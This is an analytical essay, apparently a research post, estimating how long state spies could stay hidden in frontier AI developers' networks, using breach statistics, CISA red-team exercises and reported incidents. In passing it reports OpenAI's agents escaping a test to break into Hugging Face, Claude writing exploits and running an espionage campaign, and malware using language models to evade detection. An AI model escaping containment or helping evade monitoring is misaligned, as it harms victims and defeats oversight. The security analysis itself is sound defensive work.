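The published median rises only if the scanner finds intruders whom other methods miss. If every intruder faced the same constant daily chance of detection and break-ins were steady, those hidden on any given day would also have been there for a median of 122 days. Catching a random sample of them would leave the published median unchanged.

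Something like this seems to have happened in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2017, when police warnings brought old intrusions to light and the regional median rose to 175 days. That median was misleading because it made the region look much worse overall, even though its companies were quicker in the cases they found themselves. For those cases, Mandiant reported a median of 24.5 days, compared with 42.5 in the Americas. When someone else warned the victim, the median was 305 days, compared with 124.5 in the Americas. The regional samples may have been small, but the 24.5-day median is hard to reconcile with a general decline in monitoring.

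Searches for BRICKSTORM could uncover another burst of old intrusions. In September 2025, Yoder and colleagues released a scanner for network appliances and a list of searches for companies to run. One search covers a year of mailbox records, or however much the company has kept. Finding these old intrusions could raise espionage dwell times in later editions of Mandiant's report even if companies are catching new intruders sooner. Grouping cases by the year the intruder entered would help separate the two effects, though the figures for recent years would remain incomplete until the longest intrusions had ended.

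### Victims outside one firm's caseload

Mandiant's median excludes companies that never hire it. Some of them catch spies quickly on their own, so leaving them out raises the median, while others never investigate a suspicious sign, so leaving them out lowers it. It is unknown which effect is larger.

Government bodies are an obvious target for foreign spies, but they made up only 8% of the organisations that Mandiant investigated in 2017. They can turn to public agencies such as CISA, which investigated the 510-day BRICKSTORM intrusion. If government networks are easier or harder to hide in than company networks, the median dwell time that a private firm reports will not fully reflect the difference.

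Public databases don't depend on one firm's customers, but they have large gaps. Farhang and Grossklags (2017) examined 5,856 publicly reported data breaches from the VERIS Community Database in *When to Invest in Security?*. Of these, 1,795 involved hacking or malware, and only 150 of those had an exact time to discovery. Those 150 took an average of 198 days to discover, with a range of 10 hours to six years. About 33% were discovered within 60 days and 72% within 198 days, so the median must have been between 60 and 198 days.

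The 150 cases are 8% of the hacking and malware incidents, and they may not be typical. Farhang and Grossklags had to leave out another 175 entries that gave only a unit, such as "hours" or "months". If most of those entries were in hours or days, the 198-day average is too high. Only five entries had an exact figure for the time at which data left the network. Farhang and Grossklags judged the collection of timing data insufficient. Their sample also mixes criminals with spies, so it can't confirm or correct the 122-day figure.

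### How stays of many years arise

The mixed sample is still useful for testing whether the detection rate is constant. Defenders discovered about 35 of the 150 intrusions within 20 days, a rate of roughly 1.3% a day. Between day 20 and day 198, the rate was about 0.6% a day. A constant rate with the same 198-day average would have produced about 14 discoveries in the first 20 days. The intruders who were still undetected after the first weeks were therefore harder to find, as one would expect if careless intruders are caught first.

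The same process can produce stays of nearly a decade, like Operation Highland's, even if no individual intruder becomes harder to detect. Suppose 90% of spies face a detection rate at which half would be found in 106 days. The other 10% hide on equipment that nobody checks, where finding half would take five years. The median stay for the whole group is then 122 days, the same as in the constant-rate model.

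| Time since entry | Still hidden, constant rate | Still hidden, mixed group | Daily detection rate, mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| 122 days | 50% | 50% | 0.54% |
| 1 year | 12.6% | 16.9% | 0.34% |
| 2 years | 1.6% | 8.3% | 0.09% |
| 5 years | 0.003% | 5.0% | 0.04% |

The overall detection rate falls over time because the intruders who are easier to detect are found first. After two years, about nine in ten of those still undetected are the hard-to-detect kind. After nine years, 2.9% of the original group would remain undetected, compared with about one in 130 million under a constant detection rate.

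The medians are identical, but the mean stay is 401 days in the mixed group, compared with 176 under a constant rate. Under a constant rate, an intruder who has already stayed for a year would remain hidden for another 176 days on average, the same as a new arrival. In the mixed group, that intruder would remain hidden for almost four more years on average.

The 10% figure is invented and may be too high. In the mixed group, about one espionage case in 20 would last more than five years, while Mandiant's percentages for 2025 suggest only one stay that long in its entire caseload. A smaller share of well-hidden spies would still produce some very long stays.

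An individual intruder can also become harder to detect over time. Exploring a network and stealing passwords leave more signs than reading email through a working account, and the records of the break-in eventually expire. An intruder may learn what the defenders look for and avoid it.

### Tests with a known start date

In a security exercise, the attackers, called a red team, work for the defenders' side and know exactly when they got in. CISA published accounts of three of its own exercises in 2023 and 2024.

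| Organisation tested | How the test began | Length | What staff noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large infrastructure operator, 2022 | The operator requested it | Three months | Nothing in the covert phase, then 3 of 13 deliberately noisy actions |
| Federal agency, 2023 (SILENTSHIELD) | Without notice to defenders | About eight months, of which five were covert | Some suspicious activity, but the security team didn't recognise an intrusion |
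| Another infrastructure operator, published in 2024 | The operator requested it | About three months | Much of the activity on Linux machines, after CISA reported a weakness |

SILENTSHIELD comes closest of the three to measuring dwell time. CISA designed it to imitate a long operation by a foreign state and to measure how long such an intruder could remain. After five months, the red team told the tested agency's security team about the exercise. The agency had not asked CISA whether any suspicious activity was part of a test, and did not seem to be investigating it. The dwell time was therefore at least five months, since the red team's announcement ended the covert phase.

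The agency had several chances to end the red team's intrusion sooner. Its EDR software blocked some of the team's tools, but staff didn't always read the alerts as part of their daily work. A fault caused one tool to send 8 GB of continuous traffic in one afternoon, and the monitoring systems didn't flag it. CISA also told a few trusted contacts at the agency about a weakness the team had used, but the agency took more than two weeks to fix it and didn't thoroughly investigate the affected servers.

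System administrators spent weeks investigating strange network behaviour without the security team's knowledge. The red team could see what they were doing, so it moved its software and changed the address the software contacted. CISA describes the intrusion as undetected for the full five months, but the administrators had evidence that could have led to a discovery. The dwell time would be shorter if their suspicion counted as detection.

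CISA could also compare the agency's reconstruction of the breach with what the red team had actually done. The red team had changed the dates on files, and the agency's analysts trusted those dates and misjudged when the breach began. The agency kept logs for only 60 to 90 days, so by the fifth month, records from the first two or three months would have expired. The red team deliberately left the logs alone, but a real intruder could have tampered with them and made the breach even harder to date. CISA did not publish the size of the error, but the case shows that investigators can get a start date wrong even when the intrusion is recent.

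Finding one part of an intrusion did not reveal the rest. After the agency's staff identified one of the red team's programs, they wrote a rule that found several similar programs but missed the other six families of control software the team was using.

### Noisy actions and outside warnings

In 2022, CISA's red team tested an infrastructure operator that had what the agency called a mature security posture and regularly commissioned its own tests. CISA (2023) reports that the operator didn't detect the team. After the covert phase, the team carried out 13 actions intended to provoke a response. The operator didn't respond to ten of them, including sending 1 GB of imitation sensitive data out of the network, creating new administrator accounts and locking several administrators out.

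Three actions did get a reaction. Staff stopped a large search of the company's directory of users and computers and isolated the machine involved. Antivirus software deleted a well-known malicious file, and four employees reported a simulated ransomware attack. Nobody noticed the data transfer, however, and Mandiant's figures show the same contrast between criminals and spies.

During its three months in the network, the red team reached workstations connected to two sensitive systems but neither system itself. A multifactor authentication prompt blocked its attempt on one, and the team ran out of time before it could try its plan for the other. A spy in the same position would have had a long dwell time but no observation window for either system.

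Defenders did much better in the exercise described in CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, but only after the red team reported a serious weakness to the operator. The operator's staff then began to look for intruders, declared an incident a week later, and over several weeks removed the team from all but four machines. They discovered its access to an important management server by noticing that someone was using a key at unusual times and for unusually long periods.

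By then the red team had taken control of a server holding the Windows network's passwords, having reached it about two weeks after entering the network. Both sides eventually agreed that the defenders would stop removing the team and only report what they saw, so that the exercise could continue. This means the test has no natural dwell time. It does suggest why a warning from the police or a security firm can matter so much, because staff who had missed the red team found much of its activity once they knew where to start.

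### How much weight the exercises can bear

The two exercises without a detection are consistent with the 122-day median, but also with much longer ones, even four years. Under the constant-rate model with that 122-day median, 42% of spies would stay hidden for five months and 60% for three, so the chance of both results is about 25%. Even if all three months of the 2022 test count, the two exercises contain only about 243 days without a detection. By the usual 95% standard, that rules out only medians shorter than about 56 days.

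Three organisations are also too few to represent all the networks that spies target. Two of them asked for the test, perhaps because they took security more seriously than most or already doubted their own. CISA publishes these accounts to teach other defenders, so it might be less likely to publish an exercise in which staff caught the red team quickly.

Friendly attackers differ from real spies in ways that skew the result in both directions. CISA's teams reported dangerous weaknesses to the organisations they were testing, which gave defenders clues that a spy would not. They also had only a few months to reach their targets, whereas a real intruder can wait for years and do less each day. The federal agency's defenders were used to catching internal red teams, which used familiar methods. When CISA's team used different methods, it avoided nearly all of the agency's detection rules.

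## What is known about intruders at AI developers

No frontier AI developer seems to have disclosed both the start date and the detection date of a state intrusion into its own network, though a disclosure in a little-read filing could have been missed. Microsoft is arguably an exception, because it trains AI models and published both dates for the Russian intrusion of 2023–24, but its best-known AI products ran on OpenAI's models at the time. Google detected an attack from China in December 2009 and announced it the next month, long before it trained anything like today's models.

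The publicly known incidents at AI developers involved an unnamed hacker, security researchers, employees and AI agents. They give some idea of how intruders get in and what they can reach, but very little idea of how long state-sponsored intruders would go undetected.

### Why silence is weak evidence

An intrusion becomes public only if someone detects it and someone then reveals it. If defenders detected half of all state intrusions at AI developers, and one in five of those became public, any given intrusion would have a 10% chance of becoming public. A person who thought it 50% likely that a state had broken into a certain developer should then lower that estimate only to about 47% (0.45 / 0.95) on learning that no intrusion there had become public. If 70% of intrusions became public, the estimate should fall to about 23%.

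The true chance is probably nearer the low figure, because developers can keep an incident secret for a long time. OpenAI told its staff about a breach in April 2023, and the public learned of it 15 months later from the New York Times. US-listed companies have to report material break-ins to investors, which is how the F5, HPE and Microsoft cases became public. OpenAI was privately owned in 2023, and Anthropic went public only in November 2026. Google and Meta have been listed for years, so their silence is slightly stronger evidence that they had no break-in, but they don't have to report one they consider immaterial.

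Silence doesn't show that spies are well hidden, either. A developer with no spies in its network would also have nothing to disclose.

### Break-ins at OpenAI and Hugging Face

In early 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed the company's latest technologies. According to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* (2024), the hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its AI. Executives told staff and the board but not the police, because they considered the breach limited. Fortune (2024) adds that the hacker was not thought to have links to a foreign government. The evidence for that belief is not public. The dates of entry and detection are not public either, so the dwell time is unknown. The breach is still relevant because a rival state would want months of access to a forum where researchers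 discuss unfinished work.

In July 2026, researchers at Hacktron, a security company, got further, according to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*. They began with Discourse, an outside service that hosts OpenAI's community forum, and on 23 July they found a flaw in how it handled certain image files. They asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to write code that exploited the flaw, but it failed. Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day Claude had produced a working attack.

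The researchers could then read sign-in tokens, which a website accepts as proof that a user has already logged in. Some of the tokens belonged to OpenAI employees and also worked on ChatGPT. The researchers could use an employee's ChatGPT account to read files in a private code repository called Monorepo. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told Mint that the repository holds the company's algorithmic secrets, though probably not its model weights. The researchers say they proposed a harmless change to one file to prove they had access, then stopped when they realised how sensitive the data was. OpenAI found only "limited reads" in its own review and revoked the tokens.

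These intruders reached valuable code about a day after finding the flaw, and then reported themselves, so the case does not show how soon OpenAI would have noticed a spy. A spy quietly using the same tokens would have looked much like an employee using ChatGPT, but would have needed another, longer-lasting way in before the tokens stopped working.

In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No state was involved. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, so detection took at most five days. That is a poor guide to how long espionage goes undetected, because a large automated attack is likely to be easier to notice than a spy reading email. OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible on 20 July, nine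 days after the attack began. This slower recognition is more troubling, because a company that runs many agents has to tell their activity apart from an intruder's.

### Insiders and suppliers

Some of the closest cases to state espionage involve people the developers hired. US prosecutors allege that an OpenAI employee hid a recorder in an executive meeting room in late September 2026. SecurityWeek's *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) describes him as an engineer. OpenAI's security staff found the recorder two days later, according to Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office*. The FBI found a second one in a bag. OpenAI saw no sign that he had improperly taken weights, source code or customer data. He is charged with unlawfully intercepting conversations, which doesn't require a link to any government.

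An earlier case at Google lasted much longer. According to a US indictment of 2024, an engineer with legitimate access to files about Google's AI data centres began copying them to a personal account in May 2022. Google noticed in December 2023, about 18 months later. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The espionage offence covers theft meant to benefit a foreign government, whether or not that government ordered it, so the conviction doesn't establish that the theft was state-sponsored.

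Anthropic told investors before its stock market listing that it had already been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). The North Korean IT workers in Mandiant's cases got into companies the same way. In the quoted passage, Anthropic does not say whether it hired any of these applicants.

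Suppliers are targets too, although the best-known recent allegation involves personal contacts rather than a network intrusion. In late October 2026, US media reported that American agencies were investigating a businesswoman's ties to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, and to Chinese intelligence. UA.News' *A Chinese Spy, Jensen Huang, and Falling Stock Prices* (2026) says she had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia equipment in two years. The allegations are unproven. According to PBS News' *China dismisses claims of spy plot involving Nvidia CEO Huang* (2026), Nvidia said it had no reason to believe anyone had compromised its trade secrets, and China rejected the claims.

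### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

Much of the debate about developers' security uses a framework from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. The framework sorts attacks into five classes by the resources behind them and defines a matching security level for each. A developer is at level 3, for example, if it can probably stop most class 3 attacks.

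| Class of attack | Typical attacker | Level needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | 1 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | 2 |
| 3 | Organised cybercriminals and insiders | 3 |
| 4 | Leading state services on ordinary operations | 4 |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 5 |

Nevo and colleagues describe class 4, the second-highest class of attacker, as about 100 people working for a year with up to $10 million, and class 5, the highest, as about 1,000 people working for several years with up to $1 billion. They thought developers could not yet withstand class 5 attackers, and that doing so would take years of work and help from governments.

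An attack's class depends on how much effort the state puts into it. Russia's foreign intelligence service is capable of a class 4 attack, yet it entered Microsoft's systems by guessing the password of an old test account. Even a well-funded service will take an easy route if one exists, so a developer that wants to resist states has to get the basic protections right everywhere.

The levels are also less useful against long-term spying than against the theft of weights, which they were designed around. A developer could reach level 4 for its weights while an intruder read its email. Weights are very large files, and a developer can keep them on a few machines, restrict who handles them and limit how much data leaves. Many employees need access to researchers' messages and code, and a spy can steal an idea by copying a single paragraph.

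### How well protected the developers are

*AI 2027* (2025), a forecast written as a story by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, puts its fictional leading developer at RAND's security level 2 in early 2026. This is an informed guess by outsiders, not based on an inspection. Anthropic's 2025 safety policy set a security standard meant to stop most attackers, but excluded state programmes that specifically targeted the company.

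Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports. The delay implies that Anthropic judged its existing protection too weak for the new model.

People close to the developers have criticized their security more bluntly. After the 2023 breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, warned the board in a memo that the company was doing too little to stop China and other states from stealing its secrets. OpenAI disputed his description of its security. In *Nvidia's Spy Scandal Exposes Leaks in America's Prized AI Secrets*, Hayes quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, as saying in 2026 that "we are not able to adequately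 secure AI developments". Hayes also repeats a report that the founders of the startup Cathedral got into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours, but this is second-hand and too thinly supported to rely on.

Neither Aschenbrenner's warning nor Christiano's remark is a claim that spies are in place today. Critics who believe spies are probably there have to infer it from three premises: states want these secrets, the developers' defences are too weak to stop a determined state, and spies elsewhere have stayed hidden for months or years. Each premise is plausible, but a state that could break in may not have done so, or may have lost its access since.

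It can be reasonable to believe that a state has an intruder inside some AI developer while doubting that it has one inside any particular developer. If five developers each independently had a 20% chance of harbouring a state intruder, the chance that at least one did would be 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). That chance would be lower if intrusions tended to occur together, for instance because one intelligence service used the same flaw against several developers.

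The developers describe extensive defences. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and separates parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". A former FBI agent has been its head of corporate security since August 2025, and a former head of the US National Security Agency sits on its board. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its own staff, and told the newspaper that it vets employees strictly, controls access and monitors for insider threats. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building that houses its most advanced AI laboratory.

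Most of these measures address spies who enter the premises or get hired, and would do little against a backdoor on a firewall. To judge how soon a developer would find such a backdoor, outsiders would need to know whether it monitors its network appliances, how long it keeps their logs, and how quickly its staff detect unannounced red-team attacks. OpenAI says its security programme is designed to protect against everyone from insiders to nation states, but CISA's tests showed that a well-regarded programme can fall far short of its design.

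### How an AI developer differs from an ordinary technology firm

High tech was the largest sector in Mandiant's 2025 caseload, at 17%, overtaking finance, which had led for two years. This share doesn't measure a technology company's risk of a break-in, because it also depends on how many such companies there are and how many hire Mandiant. Frontier AI developers can be only a small part of the sector, and they differ from the rest in several ways that affect how long a spy could stay in their networks.

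AI developers' secrets are unusually valuable to rivals. Anthropic accuses operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba of using more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities for their own models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) gives a total of over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. If Anthropic is right, a competitor made a large effort to get the model's answers alone, and the code behind them would presumably be worth more. However, these accounts were outside Anthropic's internal network, and the accusation concerns a company, not a spy agency.

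Developers also grow fast. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, and $16.8 billion of its $35 billion in revenue over the past year came in the previous three months. A company growing this fast keeps adding accounts, software and contractors, so unfamiliar activity is normal and a spy's logins stand out less. Old equipment should be less of a problem than at a long-established firm, though a test system can become neglected within a year.

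AI developers do much of their computing on other companies' machines. Anthropic has committed $111 billion to Google's cloud, $110 billion to Amazon's and $31 billion to Microsoft's, and up to $86 billion to two smaller providers, Nscale and Lambda. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic lists this dependence among its risks as a vulnerability. A developer's security team may be unable to see an intruder at a supplier, as at the company that VerdantBamboo entered through the firm managing its IT. Mandiant also finds that intruders steal keys and access tokens from online software providers and use them to enter customers' systems, much as the Hacktron researchers did through Discourse.

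Relatively few people and repositories hold the most important secrets. An intruder who reaches one of these searches less, and so has fewer chances to trigger an alert. This concentration also helps defenders, who know which repositories to watch most closely.

Developers employ strong engineers and have the newest AI models before anyone else. OpenAI used its models to identify the hidden recorder, and similar tools could process far more logs than people can. But intruders also use AI. Anthropic says that hackers whose methods resembled those of Midnight Blizzard, the group that broke into Microsoft and HPE, used AI to build a system that detected when security software had flagged their malware and rewrote the malware until the software stopped flagging it.

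No single case combines all these features, but several share some of them.

| Case | Similar to an AI developer | Different |
|---|---|---|
| BRICKSTORM's technology victims | Spies wanted source code and developers' email | The published average also covers law firms and outsourcers |
| F5 | Spies reached code and engineers' technical notes | They reportedly stayed silent for a year, so saw little new work |
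| Microsoft | Skilled security team; spies read leaders' email | It made the email system under attack and already knew the group |
| Operation Highland | Valuable machines on an isolated network | Nobody checked the login software for years |
| North Korean IT workers | Applicants with false identities | Most wanted wages, not research |

The BRICKSTORM technology victims are the best match for what a rival would want, and Microsoft for the quality of the defenders.

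## How long a rival could keep watching a frontier AI developer

A state intruder who gets into a frontier AI developer's network would probably stay for months. Mandiant's median length of stay is 14 days for all cases and 122 days for espionage, and its mean for BRICKSTORM is 393 days. Operation Highland is an extreme case, at about a decade. For a leading intelligence service that has made the developer a priority, 393 days is the best estimate, although it rests on few cases.

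### The case for weeks

The 14-day median covers both spies and criminals, so it is a poor estimate for espionage. If the daily chance of detection were constant, a median of 122 days would mean defenders find only about 8% of spies in the first 14 days.

A stay of several weeks is more plausible. Microsoft's own staff found Russian intruders after about seven weeks, and a frontier developer might find intruders as quickly because it knows which repositories and accounts matter most and can watch them closely.

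An intelligence agency watching a hacking group's servers may spot a new intrusion before the victim does, and it has good reason to warn an important AI company. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, the median dwell time was 26 days when an outsider gave the warning.

However, that median includes criminal cases, and an agency can only warn about activity it has seen. The BRICKSTORM intruders used a different control domain for each victim, which makes it hard to trace them from one victim to the next. A warning doesn't guarantee a full clean-up either, and HPE received a second one six months after its first. Detection within weeks is most likely when the intruders make a mistake or use methods the defenders already know.

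### The case for a year or more

A state can assign its best people to a target it values highly and let them use software flaws that nobody else knows about. Mandiant estimates that in 2025 attackers began exploiting a flaw an average of seven days before its fix came out, so installing fixes promptly would not have kept many of them out. Mandiant also investigated attacks on companies that develop AI technologies in 2025, but it doesn't name the companies or say whether any of the attackers worked for a state.

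Like the intruders behind BRICKSTORM, the Iranian espionage group UNC1549 kept its access for very long periods, ranging from months to two years or more, at organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. It often got in through suppliers, on which AI developers also rely heavily. In one case it used stolen credentials to sign in to a virtual desktop that the victim had set up for an outside vendor, got around the limits on which programs could run there, and moved into the victim's network.

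The main weakness of the 393-day average is that it may rest on only about five cases. Mandiant found BRICKSTORM in 1.2% of its 2025 investigations, or about five of the 412 cases inferred from its percentages. The average may include some cases outside that count, but if it doesn't, a single long intrusion could have raised it by months.

Leaving out undetected intrusions lowers the published median dwell time. If defenders never find 30% of intrusions, a published median of 122 days corresponds to a median of about 220 days for all intrusions.

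A reasonable central estimate is 122 days for a state group that uses familiar methods against a well-monitored developer. A leading intelligence service would more likely hide on equipment that can't run EDR, as the BRICKSTORM intruders did, so a mean of about 393 days is a better estimate for it. Half of those intrusions would still end within about nine months.

An intruder could go undetected for a decade only in a part of the network that almost nobody checks. No intrusion at Anthropic could have lasted that long, because the company was founded in 2021. Young companies also replace equipment often, which can remove a backdoor by accident.

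### How much AI progress each stay covers

The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines each model's results on many tests into one score. The record score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch had earlier estimated about 15.

Another measure is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put the doubling time at about four months.

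| Length of stay | Rise in the record index score | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About half a point | 8% |
| 122 days | About 5 points | Doubles |
| 393 days | 15–16 points | About nine times (just over three doublings) |

A spy who stayed in OpenAI's network for 120 days could have watched the company go from o1 to o3, which it released in April 2025. The record score rose from 142.7 to 147.1 in that time. A spy who stayed for 393 days could have watched it go from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, released almost 13 months later. GPT-5 scores 150, and Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra's score as 166.

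The half-point figure for a 14-day stay is smaller than the margin of error for a single model, which is about a point and a half either way for o3. A ten-year stay ending today would have begun before Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind current language models, so neither trend is meaningful over such a long period.

Index points are also a poor guide to how well a model does a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two in the title, which lead the index.

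The table also doesn't measure how much a rival gains. Anyone can use a model once the developer releases it, so the spy's advantage is seeing the work earlier and learning how the developer did it.

### A hypothetical intruder at Anthropic

In a hypothetical case, a state intruder enters Anthropic's network on 9 June 2026, the day the company released Fable 5 according to CodingFleet, and staff detect the intruder 122 days later, on 9 October. No public evidence suggests that this happened.

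The intruder would have been in the network during five launches, but not necessarily with access to the research. If it needed 60 days to reach the research systems, it could have observed them for 62 days, starting on 8 August.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Day of the stay | Days of research access before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9 June | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 5 | Late July | About 45 | 0 |
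| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 84 | 24 |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 105 | 45 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Late September | About 110 | About 50 |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 153 (after detection) | 62 |

Only three of the five launches fall inside the observation window. The intruder might have learned most about Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released a month after the intrusion ended. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes work that the models did for the company's engineers before release. Anthropic hasn't published a start date for training, but some of the development probably took place during those 62 days.

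A list of public launches leaves out part of what an intruder could watch, because Anthropic also uses models that the public never sees. Webtekno's *Anthropic, Yeni Claude Fable 5.2 ve Mythos 5.2 Modellerini Tanıttı* reports that Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check, and that an unreleased version of Claude had previously needed 11 days.

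A 14-day stay would have ended on 23 June, before the intruder reached any research. A 393-day stay would last until 7 July 2027 and cover Fable 5.2 as well as the next eight months of releases.

### Presence and observation

The 60 days in the example are an assumption, and the real figure varies widely. The intruders in CISA's BRICKSTORM case had internal passwords by the second day, while CISA's own red team spent three months inside an infrastructure operator without getting into either of the sensitive systems it was targeting.

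| Days needed to reach research | Window in a 122-day stay | Window in a 393-day stay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 days | 391 days |
| 60 | 62 days | 333 days |
| 120 | 2 days | 273 days |

A delay of 60 days removes half of the shorter stay but only 15% of the longer one. It also gives defenders time to prevent any observation. If the daily chance of detection were constant and the median stay were 122 days, defenders would catch 29% of intruders before day 60. The other 71% would then stay for a median of 122 more days, the same as new arrivals.

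Some intruders can begin collecting information before they reach a research system. Mandiant describes spies who used the traffic-recording functions built into network devices to intercept sensitive data and unencrypted passwords. This method would reveal much less at a developer that encrypts its internal traffic.

An observation window also counts only the days on which the intruder can see new work, but even a short window can reveal a great deal about past research. An intruder who first opens a researcher's mailbox on day 60 can read years of old messages that afternoon. A long window lets the intruder follow decisions as staff make them, and this doesn't require constant activity. An intruder who signs in once a week misses little and leaves fewer traces than one who signs in every day.

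### Coming back after eviction

A state that loses its access can try again. If each stay lasts *D* days and each gap lasts *G* days, the intruder is present for this share of the time:

*D* / (*D* + *G*)

Stays of 122 days with gaps of 60 days give 122/182, or 67%. The intruder would break in about twice a year.

| Length of each stay | Present, with 60-day gaps | Present, with 180-day gaps |
|---|---|---|
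| 14 days | 19% | 7% |
| 122 days | 67% | 40% |
| 393 days | 87% | 69% |

The intruder has access to research for a smaller share of the time than it spends in the network. If it needs 60 days to reach the research after each break-in, 122-day stays give access only 34% of the time. But a returning intruder already knows the network and may still have working credentials. If the search takes ten days on each return, the share rises to 62%.

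The group that Volexity calls VerdantBamboo got back in with stolen administrator credentials. Mandiant also found attackers in 2025 using keys and tokens they had stolen in earlier operations. Programs use these to connect to one another, and some stay valid after the user logs out. A company that changes every employee's password but not its programs' tokens may leave attackers a way back in.

A gap in access can be much shorter than the victim believes if the intruders kept spare backdoors, as those behind BRICKSTORM usually did. Defenders can also lengthen the gap, because after an investigation they know the group's methods and have usually fixed the flaw it used, so the group needs another way in.

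Even a real gap in access hurts the rival less than the table suggests, because messages and research notes that staff write while the intruder is away are usually still there when the intruder returns. The rival then learns of them up to 60 days late, and the record index score rises by about two points over 60 days. A gap does the most harm to a rival that needs to react quickly, for example by copying a new training method before the developer releases the model.

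### What regular searches achieve

Mandiant advises companies to search their networks routinely for intruders instead of waiting for an alert, and says this can shorten dwell times considerably. It doesn't say by how much, but a simple model can give an estimate.

Suppose staff search every *I* days, and each search has a probability *p* of finding an intruder who is there. An intruder who arrives at a random time waits *I*/2 days for the first search, on average. It takes 1/*p* searches on average to find the intruder, so after the first there are 1/*p* − 1 more, each *I* days apart. The expected stay is:

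*I*/2 + *I*(1/*p* − 1) = *I*(1/*p* − 1/2)

| Time between searches | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 85 days | 35 days | 18 days |
| 90 days | 255 days | 105 days | 55 days |
| 180 days | 510 days | 210 days | 110 days |

Making searches more effective shortens the expected stay slightly more than making them more frequent. With a search every 90 days and *p* = 0.3, the expected stay is 255 days. Searching twice as often reduces it to about 128 days, while doubling *p* reduces it to 105. By the same formula, quarterly searches with a 21% chance of success would result in an average stay of 393 days.

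If ordinary monitoring alone gives a median stay of 122 days, the mean is 176 days. Adding quarterly searches that each have a 60% chance of finding the intruder would reduce the mean to about 67 days, if the two methods work independently.

*p* depends mostly on where staff look. Yoder and colleagues put an equipment inventory first in their steps for finding BRICKSTORM, because staff can't search a device they have forgotten. Next they recommend checking the internet traffic of network appliances. The address used to manage an appliance should normally contact the internet only to download updates or send crash reports, so any other lasting connection is suspicious. This check can work even if the malware is new.

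A less thorough search can miss an intruder completely. In one case Mandiant investigated, the intruder ran a hidden virtual machine as an ordinary process on the victim's virtualisation server. The server's list of virtual machines didn't include it, so staff who relied on that list would have missed it however often they checked.

Cases like this break the formula's main assumption, that each search has the same chance of success regardless of earlier results. Suppose the average *p* is 0.6, but 80% of intruders have a 0.75 chance of being found by each search and the other 20% are on equipment that no search covers. The first search finds 60% of intruders, as the formula predicts. After four searches, about 20% are still hidden, whereas the formula predicts less than 3%. Repeating the same searches would not find the remaining intruders, so the company has to search other equipment.

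A developer can estimate its own *p* by having a red team hide a harmless backdoor and seeing whether the next search finds it. The red team should sometimes choose a firewall or a virtualisation server, because a test on an ordinary laptop is weak evidence of how well the search works in the places where spies prefer to hide.

### How AI could change the length of stays

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. People chose the targets and made a few important decisions. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and some of the passwords Claude listed as obtained didn't work.

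AI of this kind could shorten the search for valuable systems. If it cut the time to reach research from 60 days to 10, an intruder who stayed 122 days could watch that research for 112 days instead of 62. But an AI that tries many things quickly creates more activity for defenders to notice. If the faster work led to detection 50 days sooner, the intruder would still have only 62 days to watch.

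Anthropic could see this campaign because the hackers were using its service, so the AI supplier became a new kind of outside detector. A leading intelligence service could avoid such detection by running a freely available model on its own computers.

AI can also help intruders hide. In 2025, Mandiant found malware that queried a language model while running to evade detection. Another program, QUIETVAULT, looked for AI tools on the victim's computer, used them to search for configuration files, and then tried to steal tokens that give access to stored code. At an AI developer, most engineers probably have such tools, and a search by one of these tools would look normal. Even so, Mandiant concluded that ordinary human and technical failures caused the vast majority of successful break-ins that year.

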